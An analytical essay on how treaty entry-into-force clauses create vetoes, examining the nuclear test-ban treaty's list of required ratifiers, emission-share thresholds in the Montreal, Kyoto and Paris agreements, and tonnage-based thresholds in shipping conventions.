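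The treaty's withdrawal article requires a party to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Russia did not have to follow it when it withdrew its ratification, because the treaty is not in force. A long wait for the last ratifications therefore leaves early ratifiers freer to leave than they would be if the treaty had taken effect. Sweden argued at the 2025 conference that Russia, which is still a signatory, must continue to respect the treaty. As a signatory, Russia has a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and a nuclear test would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

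On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some listeners thought he meant a return to nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms-control podcast, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and does so without nuclear explosions.

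Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Soon afterwards, Admiral Richard Correll of US Strategic Command said neither country was conducting nuclear tests. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up with American knowledge.

China has since been accused more specifically of testing in secret by decoupling, which means exploding a device inside a large underground cavity so that weaker seismic waves reach distant sensors. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, reported that it set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. The experiment imitated decoupling, as Trevithick (2026) explained in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel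 Conventionally*.

Three weeks later, Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. In November, Comănescu (2026) reported in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, had warned that Moscow would answer any test by another state with proportionate measures. Ulyanov also thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

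The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen a few days later. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What works before entry into force

On 19 November 1996, without waiting for the 44 named states to ratify, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to get the verification system ready and encourage ratification. Its secretariat started work in Vienna the following March, and it now has more than 300 staff and costs about $140 million a year. People usually call the Commission by the name of the body it is preparing, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO).

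The commission's main achievement is a worldwide network of sensors that detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories had been certified, or 91% of the total, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). States that have not ratified also take part. That year the commission certified a new station in China and revalidated one in the United States. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It also helps with tsunami warnings, which gives governments a reason to pay for it whatever happens to the treaty.

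The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, because on-site inspection, the last of the treaty's four means of verification, becomes available only after entry into force. Robert Floyd, its executive secretary, explained this limit in an interview with Коммерсантъ, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). When he spoke, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia, with some playing the inspectors and others the inspected state. It was the first exercise on that scale since 2014.

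This gap affects the argument about hidden tests. Sensors can pick up a suspicious signal, but if a state has muffled the explosion, the signal may be too weak to identify. Inspectors on site could look for physical evidence. For now, the United States can accuse China and China can deny it, but neither can use the treaty to prove its case.

The legal duty itself is also missing. The nuclear powers' voluntary promises not to test do not have "the same permanent and legally binding effect" as a treaty in force, in the words of the declaration prepared for the 2025 conference. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, so they do not have even a signatory's limited duty.

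Most states have nevertheless behaved as if the ban were in force. More than 2,000 nuclear tests took place between 1945 and the treaty's adoption, and fewer than twelve in the three decades since, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has tested since. The treaty cannot have made the big powers stop, although Floyd credits it with this change. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations had begun, and China and France stopped in 1996 after finishing the tests they thought they needed. Computer models and experiments without a nuclear chain reaction have also reduced the need for full tests. The United States has carried out more than 20 such experiments since the treaty was negotiated, according to Reaching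 Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The treaty may well have made resuming tests more embarrassing, and its monitoring network makes an ordinary test very hard to hide.

### The conferences on entry into force

Under Article XIV, if the treaty has not entered into force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the ratifying states can ask for a conference, as UNODA's *History of the Treaty* explains. The conference examines how far the states have met the requirement and decides by consensus on measures to speed up ratification. It cannot shorten the list of states that must ratify. The first conference met in Vienna in October 1999, and there has been one every two years since.

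Ten listed states ratified after that first meeting, the last of them in 2012, but it is unknown whether the conferences persuaded any of them. The fourteenth conference, in September 2025, agreed on a declaration regretting "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the listed states. The declaration's fifteen measures include a list of volunteer countries, regional seminars, training, legal help for governments that want to ratify, and support for an annual day against nuclear tests. None of them offers India or the United States anything it wants, or penalizes either country for staying out.

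The conferences keep some of the holdouts talking. China, Egypt and Israel spoke in support of the treaty's purpose in 2025, according to CTBTO (2025), and Egypt and Israel joined the declaration urging them to ratify. But attendance was thin, and El Salvador's delegate asked what message governments were sending by making speeches to a practically empty room.

### Three treaties with easier clauses

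The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also named states, but only three. It required ratification by its depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and by forty other states, and it entered into force within two years. The three had led the negotiations and wanted the treaty, so naming them gave a veto to governments with little reason to use it. France and China, which also had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

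The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, with no particular state required. Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification at the end of October 1996, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. When Hungary deposited its ratification, neither the United States nor Russia, which had the two largest declared stockpiles, had ratified.

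The date changed the debate in Washington, where the Senate had been putting off a vote. If the United States missed it, Americans would have no part in setting up the organisation that would run the inspections, and US chemical companies would face restrictions on trade with members. The Senate consented on 24 April and the United States ratified the next day. Russia followed in November.

A low threshold, which lets a treaty start without reluctant states, may not be enough to draw them in. The convention also had advantages that the test ban lacks. Its members could withhold trade from outsiders, and US law already obliged the army to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining required little more of the United States. A country outside a test ban would have no seat on the governing council and no right to request inspections, but it would lose no trade.

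The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in July 2017, needed ratification by any fifty states and entered into force on 22 January 2021. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a project that tracks the treaty, counted 74 parties at the end of 2025, none of them nuclear-armed, and another state has ratified since. Коммерсантъ's *Конференция стран—участниц ДЗЯО пройдет без представителей ядерных держав* reported that none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend the treaty's first review conference, on 30 November 2026. Those nine had 9,745 warheads ready for use in early 2026, up from 9,272 in 2017, according to the Ban Monitor. The treaty's supporters hope it will stigmatise nuclear weapons over time, and for that purpose a quick start without the nuclear-armed states makes sense.

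| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time from opening to entry into force | Armed states outside at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | the US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 20 months | China and France, among others |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | any 65 | 51 months | Russia, among others |
| Test-ban treaty (1996) | all 44 in Annex 2 | not in force after 30 years | not applicable |
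| Prohibition treaty (2017) | any 50 | 40 months | all nine nuclear-armed states |

### Was Annex 2 a mistake?

Many supporters of the test ban think Article XIV made entry into force too difficult. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy called it the treaty's "Achilles heel" because broad support was not enough to bring the ban into legal effect. If any 65 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have entered into force many years ago. Inspections would be available, and Britain and France would be legally bound not to test.

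The usual objection to a test ban that could take effect without China and the United States is that it would have bound only the willing, and the record largely supports this. Inspectors can go only where a state has accepted them, so nobody would have had the right to inspect either country's test site. The treaty might also have lost Russia. When Russia ratified in 2000, it knew that the ban would not bind it until it bound the United States. In 2023 it withdrew its ratification to match the American position, which suggests that it cared about parity and might not have ratified a treaty that bound it but not the United States. It is harder to judge whether such a treaty would have changed the Senate's 1999 vote against ratification. Working inspections might have answered part of the complaint about verification, but not the complaint about maintaining old weapons without tests.

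Critics also blame the length of the list, with less justification. If the drafters had named only the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, seven would still be missing. If they had named only the five nuclear-weapon states, as some proposed, the United States, China and Russia would be missing today. Of the 35 listed states without nuclear weapons, only Egypt and Iran have not ratified. Those two should not have had a veto, although dropping them would not have brought the treaty into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids them to make nuclear explosives, so their signatures add the least to the ban, and requiring them made a treaty about testing a bargaining chip in Middle Eastern politics.

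The better criticism of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's list of required ratifiers is that the drafters provided no way to correct it. Article XIV lets states that have ratified meet repeatedly but not remove a name, and the treaty's amendment procedure begins only after entry into force. In 1996 North Korea had never tested a nuclear weapon. It was on the list because it ran reactors and had recently joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. It has since tested six times, and the treaty still cannot enter into force without its ratification.

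## Requiring a share of emissions

The test ban gives a veto to every state in its annex. A clause that requires a share of emissions lets its drafters avoid singling out any government, but it can still give a state a veto, and that state may not be the one the drafters were worried about. This happened with the Kyoto Protocol on climate, but not with the Montreal Protocol on ozone or the Paris Agreement, which have similar clauses.

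### The veto rule

As with the copper clause, a state can block a treaty alone if its share of emissions is above 100 − *T* per cent, where *T* is the threshold percentage. That means more than 45% if the threshold is 55%, and more than a third if it is two-thirds. The same applies to the combined share of a group of states that all refuse to join.

This assumes that every other state joins. If states holding *L* per cent have already refused, another state can block the treaty with any share above 100 − *T* − *L*. That remainder is the treaty's margin, and each refusal reduces it, so a state that had no veto when the treaty opened for signature can gain one when another drops out. A drafter can check for this by removing the largest holders one at a time and counting how many the treaty can lose and still reach *T*.

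### Montreal starts on time

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Article 16*, its entry-into-force clause (on the UN Environment Programme's website), sets 1 January 1989 as the earliest starting date. To start then, the protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated global consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Its parent treaty, a 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer, also needed twenty ratifications. If any condition was still unmet on that date, the protocol would start ninety days after the last one was met.

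The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports (FCDO 1990, the official British print). A country that made the chemicals and exported all of them would have added nothing toward the threshold. The European Community could also ratify, but its ratification did not count in addition to those of its member states.

Under the veto rule, any state with more than a third of consumption could have blocked the protocol. The text does not list national shares, so the treaty alone does not show who had a veto. The United States and the European Community were the largest consumers, and the treaty could not have reached two-thirds without both of them. The United States ratified in April 1988. The Community and most of its members waited until the second half of December, about two weeks before 1 January. The treaty-series note reproduced by Qanoon, an Omani legal website,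 confirms that the protocol met all its conditions by that date.

The fixed date probably helped, because governments knew when their duties could begin and how long they had to prepare. But the big consumers also had little reason to hold out. Each party's first duty was only to keep its consumption of the main group of chemicals at or below the 1986 level, starting in the seventh month after entry into force. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest were already developing substitutes. The American government estimated that the benefits of controls would far exceed their cost, and the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. With these incentives, a somewhat higher threshold might have worked as well.

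### Kyoto loses its largest member

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 capped the emissions of industrialised states, the Annex I parties, for 2008–2012. To enter into force, it needed ratification by at least 55 states, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The official table in UNFCCC (1997), the UN climate convention's record of the Kyoto conference, lists shares of 36.1% for the United States, 17.4% for Russia, 8.5% for Japan and 7.4% for Germany. No state could block the protocol alone, because that required a share of more than 45%.

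Two refusals could be enough to block entry into force, though, because the United States and Russia together accounted for 53.5% of the emissions counted. The United States and Japan accounted for 44.7%, so without them the other states could have met the threshold by 0.3 percentage points, but only if every state with a sizeable share had ratified.

The United States was the first country to refuse the Kyoto Protocol. Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed a resolution against any agreement that did not also limit developing countries' emissions. McLean and Stone report in *The Kyoto Protocol* that European negotiators thought this was a bargaining tactic and expected President Clinton to find a majority. Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and in March 2001 the Bush administration rejected it as "fatally flawed in fundamental ways".

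The table applies the veto rule to Kyoto and Paris as states drop out. The official Paris figures, from UNFCCC (2015), are 20.09% of world emissions for China, 17.89% for the United States and 7.53% for Russia.

| Treaty | States outside | Share held by the rest | Margin above 55% | States that could then block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | none | 100% | 45.0 | none |
| Kyoto | United States | 63.9% | 8.9 | Russia |
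| Kyoto | United States, Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 | Russia, Japan, Germany |
| Kyoto | United States, Russia | 46.5% | below threshold | treaty cannot start |
| Paris | none | 100% | 45.0 | none |
| Paris | United States | 82.1% | 27.1 | none |
| Paris | China, United States | 62.0% | 7.0 | Russia |
| Paris | China, United States, Russia | 54.5% | below threshold | treaty cannot start |

After the United States left, Kyoto could not enter into force without Russia. In *Russia*, Buchner and Dall'Olio (2004) call Russia's ratification indispensable. Japan's share of emissions was less than half a percentage point too small to also give it a veto. Australia's refusal to ratify would have given Japan and Germany a veto each, but both had already ratified when Australia announced it in June 2002.

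Some details of the table exaggerated Russia's importance, but none of them created its veto. The table used 1990 emissions, and by 2000 Russia's had fallen by an estimated 30% because its industry had collapsed. If the clause had used the lower figure for Russia and left every other entry alone, Russia's share would have been 12.9%. That is still larger than the 6.9-point margin there would have been without the United States, so Russia would still have had a veto.

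The table also left out Ukraine, an industrialised party under the treaty, because it covered only the 34 states that had submitted their first national reports by 11 December 1997. Ukraine's ratification therefore did not count towards the 55%. Including Ukraine would have removed Russia's veto only if Ukraine had emitted more than Russia.

### What Russia obtained

The Kyoto negotiators agreed that a state could use some of the carbon dioxide its managed forests absorbed to raise its emissions cap. They set the limits on this at a conference in Marrakesh in November 2001, eight months after the United States rejected the protocol. UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001) lists a limit for Russia of 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year, but raises it to 33 million in a footnote.

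Russia had asked for more. Its submission, in UNFCCC (2001), used figures its own experts had calculated from national data. It also wanted a related limit raised from the draft's 8.2 million tonnes to 9.0, and the rules adopted at Marrakesh use 9.0 for every state. The main limit rose in stages. One version of UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a draft decision that dealt only with Russia, gives 25 million tonnes. The UNFCCC version dated 10 November, the day after the conference was due to end, gives 33 million and describes the change as the correction of an error.

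Russia's limit of 33 million tonnes of carbon a year was equivalent to 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (one tonne of carbon corresponds to 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide), or about 5% of what Russia emitted in 1990. It was larger than the limits of Japan (13 million tonnes of carbon) and Canada (12 million) combined and made up nearly half of the total for all the states listed. Germany's limit was 1.24 million tonnes.

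Russia and Canada have enormous forests, which explains part of this. But Russia could also block the protocol alone, and Japan and Canada could block it together, since they accounted for 11.9% of the emissions counted and the margin was 8.9 percentage points. McLean and Stone cite an estimate that the forest credits and similar allowances raised the average target for industrialised states from 96.6% of 1990 emissions to 101%.

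Russia did not need the credits to comply, because its cap was its 1990 level and it already emitted far less than that. The credits added to a surplus it could sell to states over their caps, but the American rejection had removed the largest likely buyer. In 2001, estimates of Russia's income from these sales ran from $4 billion to $35 billion a year, but a 2004 report put it at between $150 million and $2 billion. Both ranges appear in Henry and Sundstrom (2007), *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*.

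Russia gained something more valuable in trade negotiations, the European Union's agreement to its joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia had applied in 1993, and any member could insist on a separate agreement with it first. The EU, Russia's largest trading partner, wanted it to raise its low domestic gas prices, which the EU regarded as a subsidy to Russian industry. In April 2004 a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that ratifying Kyoto was purely a matter of foreign policy for President Putin, and suggested that he offer ratification and higher gas prices in return for the EU's agreement on the WTO.

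The EU and Russia announced a deal on 21 May. Russia agreed to raise the price of gas for industrial users from $27–28 per thousand cubic metres to $49–57 by 2010, which *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), a summary of the terms, described as "in line with Russia's own energy strategy". The EU had first wanted domestic prices to match export prices of more than $100, and The Economist (2004) called the result a big win for Russia. Putin told reporters that the EU's concessions "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol" and promised to speed up ratification, according to DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004).

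Russia ratified in November 2004, and Kyoto entered into force on 16 February 2005. To join the WTO, Russia still needed agreements with the United States, China and Japan, and it did not become a member until 2012.

### Did the bargain decide it?

Neither side formally acknowledged a link between the WTO and Kyoto, and Putin denied that they had struck a formal bargain. Henry and Sundstrom think the link was real. They interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington and concluded that incentives in other areas of foreign policy and concern for Russia's image mainly explain both the decision to ratify and the delay. They do not think the protocol's own benefits mattered much.

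Some of their evidence is quite direct. In the month of the deal, Russia's envoy to the EU said ratification would depend on whether Russia saw its interests satisfied in other areas, such as the WTO. An economist at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, told them that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU dropped its demand for world-level gas prices. The headline of Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004) also linked the two, reporting that the EU had failed to get what it wanted on energy but had obtained Putin's promise on Kyoto.

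Russia had other reasons to delay. Putin's chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that Russia's economy would double within a decade and push its emissions above the cap, forcing it to buy allowances or slow its growth. Economists at Environmental Defense replied that even if the economy doubled by 2012, Russia would use only 86% of its allowance. A leading Russian climatologist doubted that human activity was a significant cause of climate change, while more than 250 members of the Russian Academy of Sciences signed a petition for ratification. This conflicting advice might have made the government hesitate even if it had nothing to gain from delay. *Why did Russia ratify the Kyoto protocol?* attributes ratification to a mixture of external and internal pressures.

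The forest credits look less important than the trade deal. Russia secured them in November 2001 but took almost three years to ratify, whereas it ratified within six months of the agreement with the EU. McLean and Stone also found no sign, across the industrialised states, that better terms at Kyoto or Marrakesh made a state more likely to ratify, or that states expected to have trouble ratifying got better terms. This is fairly good evidence that the credits did not win ratifications in general, but much weaker evidence about Russia, because a test that averages over many states can easily miss an effect on the only one with a veto. McLean and Stone themselves describe the threat of non-ratification as a potent source of leverage for Russia.

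Ratification of the Kyoto Protocol may have depended largely on a state's relationship with the EU. The EU offered most participants incentives, such as membership, and its support for Russia's bid to join the WTO fits this pattern.

The trade deal most likely decided when Russia ratified, but Russia might have ratified without it. Ratification cost Russia almost nothing, and its prime minister had announced in 2002 that it would go ahead. One Russian campaigner told Henry and Sundstrom that Putin had moved slowly to make sure the opponents' warnings were wrong. Other observers thought he had favoured ratification all along and waited to see what he could get for it. Without a veto, he would have had less reason to wait.

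This is a weakness in the argument that a pivotal state will ratify because the treaty fails if it doesn't. In the ten-state examples, every pivotal state wanted the treaty and lost 6.5 if it failed. Russia had little to lose if Kyoto failed, while the EU had ratified and campaigned for it, so the EU had more reason to make concessions.

A lower threshold would have taken away Russia's leverage. Without the United States and Russia, the other industrialised states held 46.5%, and 44.4% without Australia as well, so a threshold of 44% could have been met without all three. Although Russia was a big emitter, its participation brought no cut in emissions, because its cap was well above what it emitted, and any surplus it sold would have allowed the buyers to emit more. Russia was still the hardest state to do without, because the clause was based on what states had emitted in 1990 rather than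 how much they had promised to cut.

### Paris and the rush of 2016

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 also required 55 ratifications and 55% of emissions, but the 55% was of global greenhouse gas emissions. China, the largest emitter, was 25 points short of being able to block it alone, and no two states could have blocked it together. China, the United States and Russia held 45.51%, just enough to block it. China, the United States and the EU, whose members held 12.08%, could also have blocked it.

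The official figures are rough because UNFCCC used whatever each government had last reported by 12 December 2015. The American figure is for 2013, the Chinese for 2005, the Indian for 2000 and the Tanzanian for 1990. According to a note under the table, the total is not an accurate estimate of global emissions and serves only to apply the clause. Because the Chinese figure was old, the agreement may have been easier to block than the table suggests. If China's emissions had risen from 7.5 to more than 12.2 billion tonnes and the rest of the table had stayed the same, China and the United States together could have blocked it. Fixing the table in advance still made the clause easier to apply than Montreal's undefined "estimated global consumption", because every government could add up the percentages as countries joined.

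The Paris Agreement opened for signature in April 2016. China and the United States joined together at the start of September, bringing in 38% of global emissions out of the 55% required. The treaty needed another 17% from remaining states that accounted for 62%, so a single holdout could no longer block it or extract concessions for joining. The EU, after years of pressing others to act, risked being absent from the first meeting of the parties.

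The EU deposited its ratification on 5 October together with several member states, rather than waiting for all its members to finish ratifying, as it normally would and had done with Kyoto. A Medley of Potpourri (2021) describes worries that Britain's vote to leave might delay the process further. The EU's own deposit did not raise the percentage, because the table already counted its emissions under the members, so the increase came from the members that joined with it. India had joined a few days earlier. The agreement passed the threshold on 5 October and entered into force thirty days later, on 4 November 2016, according to the copy of the depositary record in vLex's *Paris Agreement*.

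The American election was on 8 November, and Donald Trump had promised to take the United States out of the Paris Agreement. A party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, so supporters had a strong reason to bring the agreement into force before the vote. The rule delayed the American exit, although the United States later left more than once. The next UN climate conference opened on 7 November, and governments that had ratified could take decisions at the first meeting of the parties there. The effects of the two dates are hard to separate, but neither would have produced a rush to ratify if doing so had been burdensome.

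### A better clause or an easier treaty?

Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force, while Paris took less than eleven months. Each clause required 55 states and 55% of the emissions it counted, and no state could block either treaty alone at the start, so the thresholds themselves can't explain the difference.

Part of the difference comes from which states the percentage covered. Kyoto's clause counted only industrialised states, so the United States had 36.1% of the total, compared with 17.89% under Paris. If the United States had refused to join Paris in 2016, the other states' combined share would still have been 27 points above the threshold, a margin larger than any other state's share. Counting world emissions was an improvement, but Kyoto's drafters could not easily have done the same. Only industrialised states had caps under Kyoto, so a threshold based on world emissions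 would have given weight to states whose ratification committed them to very little.

The difference in obligations explains more. Kyoto set each industrialised state a legally binding cap. Under Paris, each government chooses its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach the target. President Obama could therefore join without the approval of the Senate, whose opposition had kept the United States out of Kyoto. Reluctant governments also had no assigned cap to bargain over, whereas Russia and Japan had bargained over theirs at Marrakesh. Large emitters were unlikely to refuse such light obligations, so the clause was hardly tested.

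Later ratifications show that the Paris threshold was low. By January 2021 the only countries that had never ratified were Iran, Turkey, Iraq, Yemen, Eritrea and Libya. The first five together account for 2.8% of emissions in the official table, which has no figure for Libya. Even a 95% threshold would eventually have been met, but it would have given China, the United States and Russia vetoes, and Russia did not ratify until October 2019. With the low threshold, the agreement took effect about three years sooner and Russia had no second chance to bargain.

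The near-universal membership is weaker evidence of co-operation than it may seem, because the Paris Agreement attracted members by requiring little of them. Larger coalitions in the Magdeburg experiment also agreed on less demanding terms. A state gains little by staying out of a treaty that lets it choose its own target. The clause may have made ratification more urgent for a few months in 2016, but it gave no government a reason to promise more.

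Drafters of a treaty with costly obligations should therefore be careful about copying the Paris thresholds. If Paris had imposed strict caps, it could have entered into force without China and the United States, and its members would have borne the cost while 38% of emissions remained uncapped. That might still be worthwhile for greenhouse gases. But if states outside a treaty could cancel its benefit, a threshold that can be met without the two largest holders of what the treaty restricts is too low.

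## Counting ships, reactors and trade instead of states

The states that matter most to a climate treaty change slowly, because a country's emissions come from power stations and factories that don't move. Other quantities move between countries more easily or are harder to count. Drafters have based thresholds on ships, reactors, trade and the home countries of large companies, and some of these thresholds gave a deciding role to a government with little connection to the problem.

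### Why Panama matters in a shipping treaty

Ships take on ballast water to stay stable and discharge it in other ports, along with any organisms in it. Zebra mussels spread this way from the Black Sea to western Europe and North America, where they now block water pipes. In 2004 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention, which requires ships to treat the water. The convention would enter into force twelve months after at least 30 states with a combined 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it (IMO, 2016).

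A ship counts towards its flag state, the state where it is registered. This makes legal sense, because the flag state certifies the ship and enforces IMO rules on it. But an owner can register a ship almost anywhere. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept foreign owners for a fee. Many owners choose them for their low taxes and looser rules on crews. In October 2016 Panama had 18.02% of the world's tonnage, more than any other state (IMO, 2016), but the biggest shipowners were companies in countries such as Greece, Japan and China.

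A country that ratifies adds only the ships flying its own flag to the total, even if its companies own hundreds of others. Panama adds ships whose owners live elsewhere and can switch to another registry if Panama accepts a costly rule before its competitors do, which gives registry states a commercial reason to wait. Panama joined the ballast water convention six weeks after other states had reached the threshold, which is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it.

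### Ten months just short of 35%

By the end of November 2015, 47 states had joined, far more than the 30 required, but IMO could not tell whether they held 35% of world tonnage. IMO normally gets tonnage figures twice a year from a data company, IHS Maritime & Trade. The latest set, meant for calculating member states' dues, contained unverified numbers. It suggested that the three newest ratifications, from Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana, might have taken the convention past the threshold by a very small margin. But some members had gained tonnage since June and others had lost it, so IMO's Secretary-General asked for a full check of the figures as of the days when the three states had joined (IMO, 2015).

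In January, IMO announced in *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* (2016) that the members held at most 34.56% of world tonnage, too little to bring the convention into force. The final count, which ECO Magazine reprinted, was 34.35%. If the three new ratifications had been enough, the convention would have entered into force on 24 November 2016.

| Date | New members | Number of states | Share of world tonnage |
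|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | Morocco, Indonesia, Ghana | 47 | 34.35% |
| 7 March 2016 | Belgium | 48 | 34.82% |
| 8 March 2016 | Fiji | 49 | 34.82% |
| 26 May 2016 | Saint Lucia | 50 | 34.81% |
| June 2016 | Peru | 51 | 34.87% |
| 8 September 2016 | Finland | 52 | 35.14% |
| 19 October 2016 | Panama | 53 | 53.28% |
| June 2017 | Australia, Bahamas, Singapore and others | 59 | 65.18% |

The figures for Belgium and Fiji come from IMO (2016), which based them on tonnage at the end of February. The share IMO reported after Saint Lucia joined was slightly lower than before, because the fleets of the other members and of the rest of the world had changed. Peru then added 0.06 percentage points, according to CNSS's *BWM Convention still 0.13% short in tonnage terms as Peru accedes* (2016). Without Panama, the October figure would have been 35.26%, so the other 52 members' share had risen by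 0.12 points in six weeks, twice what Peru had added. Most of the increase in the last row came from the Bahamas and Singapore, which joined on the same day, as Lakshmi (2017) reported in *Ballast Water Management Treaty Ratifications Boost*.

The changing total explains only the last part of the thirteen years between adoption and entry into force. Shipowners had long worried about whether enough approved treatment systems would be available and how governments would test them, and IMO spent years on guidelines to address those concerns. Near the end, the changing total also meant that IMO was urging owners to install equipment when nobody could say in which year they would have to start using it. Panama could have closed the remaining gap of 0.65 points by itself, since its share was almost 28 times that size.

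### A condition that gets harder as states join

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009 deals with the dangerous and polluting work of breaking up old ships. Article 17, which appears in the NUS Centre for International Law's *2009 Hong Kong International Convention for the Safe and Environmentally Sound Recycling*, required at least 15 states, together holding 40% of world tonnage, to join before the convention took effect. To show that they had enough recycling capacity, the most these states had recycled in any one of the previous ten years had to equal at least 3% of their combined fleet.

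The third condition made sense because a treaty made up only of flag states would have left their ships with few yards that met the new rules. Five countries, Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Turkey, did more than 98% of the world's ship recycling, according to IMO, so the treaty could not work without some of them. But because the 3% was a share of the members' own fleet, each new flag state raised the amount of recycling required.

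When eleven states had joined, IMO put their recycling volume at about 1.6 million gross tons, or 0.56% of their combined fleet. That implies a fleet of about 286 million gross tons and a 3% requirement of about 8.6 million. India's accession in November 2019 brought the number of states to fifteen and added a great deal of recycling volume, but the members still had just over 30% of world tonnage. Bangladesh and Liberia joined on the same day in June 2023, which met the remaining conditions. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) gives the totals as 22 states, 45.81% of world tonnage and a recycling volume of 23.8 million gross tons, or 3.31% of the members' fleet. By then the requirement had grown with the fleet to about 21.6 million.

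A recycling volume of 23.8 million gross tons was enough for a fleet of up to about 795 million gross tons, roughly half the world's total. The Marshall Islands and Pakistan joined later, and when the convention entered into force on 26 June 2025 its members had 57.15% of world tonnage, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*. Nearly all the increase must have come from the Marshall Islands, since Pakistan has a small fleet. If the Marshall Islands had joined before Bangladesh and Liberia, the required recycling volume in June 2023 would have been about 27 million gross tons, and the convention would probably have had to wait for another large recycler to join. Under this clause, a major flag state's ratification could therefore delay the treaty by raising the recycling volume required.

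The Maritime Executive's *Liberia, Bangladesh Provide Final Signatures to Bring HKC into Force* (2023) says the formula "effectively required the approval of the leading flag states and top ship recycling nations". This gave Bangladesh some of the importance that Russia had under Kyoto, but other countries paid for something different. Since 2015 Norway had spent about $4 million on an IMO project to improve safety in Bangladesh's yards and prepare its laws for the convention. IMO credits the project with helping to persuade Bangladesh to join, though its view isn't independent because it runs the project. The money at least went towards the problem the treaty was meant to solve.

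Counting ships by flag remains a weakness now that the convention is in force. Up to 80% of the old ships scrapped in 2024 were in open registries, which critics call flags of convenience, according to a Belgian organisation's study cited in Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention*. Some had changed registry before they were scrapped. Ships can therefore count towards the threshold while in service, then move to a registry outside the treaty before they reach the yard.

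### Reactors stay where they are

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened for signature in September 1994, needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 17 of these had to come from states with at least one nuclear installation that had "achieved criticality", meaning its reactor core had sustained a chain reaction. Türkiye ratified early but had no power reactor, so it counted towards the 22 but not the 17.

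The measure is crude, because a country with one reactor counts as much as a country with a hundred, but it's easy to check. No state could block the treaty alone, since it needed only seventeen of the roughly thirty countries with power reactors. The convention entered into force on 24 October 1996. IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2024), the depositary's list, shows that it took effect for Ukraine, the site of the Chernobyl accident, in 1998 and for the United States, which had the most reactors, in 1999. The treaty could be useful before they joined because it relies mainly on members reporting on their own safety and reviewing one another. A treaty that depended on members matching each other's restraint probably could not start usefully without such important states.

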